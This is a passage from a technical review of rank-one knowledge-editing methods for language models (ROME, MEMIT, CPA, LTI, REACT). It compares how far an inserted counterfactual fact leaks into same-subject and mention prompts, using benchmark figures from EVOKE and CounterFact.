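CPA may leak less partly because its edits are narrower. The main comparison doesn't test this because it leaves out paraphrases, but other results suggest it. In a separate test on GPT-J, anchor layers that protected other properties better tended to carry the edit over to fewer paraphrases. On 1,500 question-and-answer records from zsRE, CPA scored 87.1% on the edited questions and 71.0% on paraphrases, compared with 99.9% and 94.2% for ROME. Liu and colleagues suggest that question syntax makes it harder to find a stable vector for the relation.

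Suppressing the new object also doesn't restore the right answer's original probability. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, CPA cut the new object's average probability in GPT-J from 53.1% to 7.8%, but the right answer's rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 7.0% for the right answer in the unedited model. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answer was slightly less probable with CPA than with ROME.

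Because the right answer is this weak, even a weakened new object often ranks above it. This helps explain why GPT-J scores 37.3% on EVOKE but 83.5% on CounterFact_RS, where the old answers start out strong. Scores based on which of two answers ranks higher can therefore improve much more than the model's knowledge of the subject does.

When a second ROME edit to the same subject has the same key, it replaces the first target vector, regardless of how that vector was found. A CPA vector might preserve more of the first fact because it disturbs other properties less, but Liu and colleagues leave sequences of edits to future work. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) attributes poor generalization in same-subject editing to the covariance matrix C, which a better target vector would not change.

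### Changing only the search

ROME, LTI and CPA all use the subject's name as the key for the edit, so the edit response is the same for all three and only the target vector differs. The LTI and CPA results contradict the prediction that every edit at the name leaks about as much as ROME. The shared key lets the edit reach every question about the Louvre, but the target vector seems to determine much of the damage it does.

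LTI and CPA add new objectives. A simpler test would keep the old objective and change only how the search runs. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. MEMIT and many later methods inherited a learning rate of 0.5, which makes each step of the search large, and a clamp that shortens the vector if it grows too long. Ye and colleagues reduced the learning rate to 0.01, raised the step limit from 25 to 100, and left the rest of the method unchanged.

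With the original settings, the search produced vectors far longer than those in the unedited model, and clamping didn't bring their lengths into the normal range. With the lower rate, their lengths were close to normal. The search with the lower rate also beat MEMIT with LTI on every EVOKE measure that Ye and colleagues compared, including edit success, same-subject leakage and mention leakage.

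This result is strong evidence that the target vector affects the leak, because the edit stayed at the same token and the search still aimed at the same new object. It also fits Yan and colleagues' finding that ROME writes unusually long vectors into LLaMA-2. But it covers only one method and one model. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate and number of steps for ROME on GPT-J and still got a better balance from SADR, so a slower search may not be enough in every case.

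Ye and colleagues explain the result by non-identifiability, meaning that the training data don't determine a unique solution. Many vectors make the model complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome", but they can have different effects when the question is about the architect. The edited sentence doesn't distinguish between them, so incidental settings such as the learning rate help determine which one the search finds.

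Holmov and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that if ROME and MEMIT work by hijacking attention, this may limit what such editing methods can achieve. LTI and CPA show that some improvement is possible before any such limit, but not how much. Testing Holmov's mask on CPA edits would help. If the mask reversed them as often as it reverses ordinary ROME edits, CPA would probably still depend on the same mechanism, only less strongly.

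A search could also measure the limit more directly by optimising the vector at "Louvre" for the new location while penalising changes to many of the museum's other properties, then testing it on properties left out of the search. If leakage remained across many such searches, that would be better evidence that the edit site imposes a limit.

### An edit with a switch

*REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged, which avoids a permanent response to the subject's name. It adjusts the model's internal vectors as the model runs and uses a trained classifier to determine whether a prompt calls for the edit.

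For each edit, REACT builds 512 pairs of sentences that differ only in the old and new object, such as a sentence about the Apple A5 chip that credits either Apple or Google. It reduces the resulting vectors to their main direction of difference and uses a learned transformation to turn that into a shift r. If the classifier's score for a vector h exceeds 0.5, REACT replaces it with

h′ = h + α · sign(hᵀr) · r

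where α sets the size of the shift. Otherwise h stays as it was.

On EVOKE's same-subject questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an EOS of 98.2% with REACT and 21.4% with MEMIT. On mention prompts, the scores were 74.3% and 26.0%. Ye and colleagues measured about 97.8% and 69.1% for unedited Llama 3.1, so by this measure REACT removes nearly all the leakage. In Qwen2.5 7B, REACT scored 88.6% on same-subject questions and 76.1% on mention prompts, while MEMIT scored 30.1% and 57.9%.

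The probabilities are less favourable. On same-subject questions in Llama 3.1, REACT reduced the new object's average probability to 0%, but the right answer averaged only 30%. With GRACE, another method that switches edits on and off, the right answer averaged 56%. GRACE probably left most of these answers almost unchanged, since its edits carried over to only 1% of paraphrases. REACT seems to keep the new object out of the answers but still weaken what the model knows about the subject, much as CPA does.

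A switch doesn't prevent leakage by itself, since WISE also has one and did badly on mention prompts. REACT's advantage may come from training the classifier and the shift on 10,000 CounterFact records, with a penalty for changing answers to unrelated prompts. That training took 52 GPU-hours per model and produced an extra component that has to run alongside the model. REACT therefore shows that an edit can depend on the question, but it doesn't show that a rank-one change can do this equally well.

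### Tests on mention prompts

Most of these remedies target same-subject leakage, and only some have results for prompts that merely mention the edited subject.

| Method | What it changes | Results on mention prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RETS | edit site and update formula | none reported |
| LTI | target vector | recovers 33% to 55% of ROME's loss |
| CPA | target vector | none reported |
| MEMIT with a slower search | target vector | better than MEMIT with LTI in Llama 3.1 8B |
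| REACT | internal vectors, behind a switch | 74% and 76% EOS in two models |

CPA's paper uses EVOKE but gives only one set of scores for each method. In that paper, ROME on GPT-J scores 53.1% for the new object and 1.9% for the right answer. These scores are close to Zhang and colleagues' same-subject results (54.2% and 1.8%) and far from their mention results (26.1% and 12.6%), so the scores for CPA and RETS almost certainly cover only same-subject questions.

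CPA would probably reduce mention leakage too, since a target vector that supports "Rome" less strongly outside location questions leaves less for attention to carry into other sentences. The effect of RETS is harder to predict. A bare mention of the Louvre wouldn't contain the edited key, but the opening sentence "The Louvre is in Rome" would contain it exactly, and a following question about the Eiffel Tower's location would produce a similar key at its own last token.

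The need for a remedy hasn't disappeared in newer models. Ye and colleagues measured how often the new object beat the right answer after single edits, so lower is better here:

| Model | Same subject: unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Mention: unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 30.9 | 45.2 | 72.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 50.9 | 70.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 52.7 |
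| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

These tests ask the model to complete a text, but most people use such models through a chat. Ye and colleagues found that the format matters for questions that combine two facts. When they asked a ROME-edited Qwen3.5 9B these questions as chat messages, its answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for correct use of the new fact, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. The edited model usually worked through the facts one at a time. For example, after a MEMIT edit changed a German railway station's location to Switzerland, the model correctly listed Switzerland's official languages but also invented a canton for the station.

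Reasoning in steps might also help a model notice that "Rome" can't be an architect's name. But it could spread a leak, because every answer that repeats the subject's name triggers the edit again. Ye and colleagues used the chat format only for questions that depend on the new fact. Testing EVOKE's same-subject and mention prompts in that format would show which effect is stronger.
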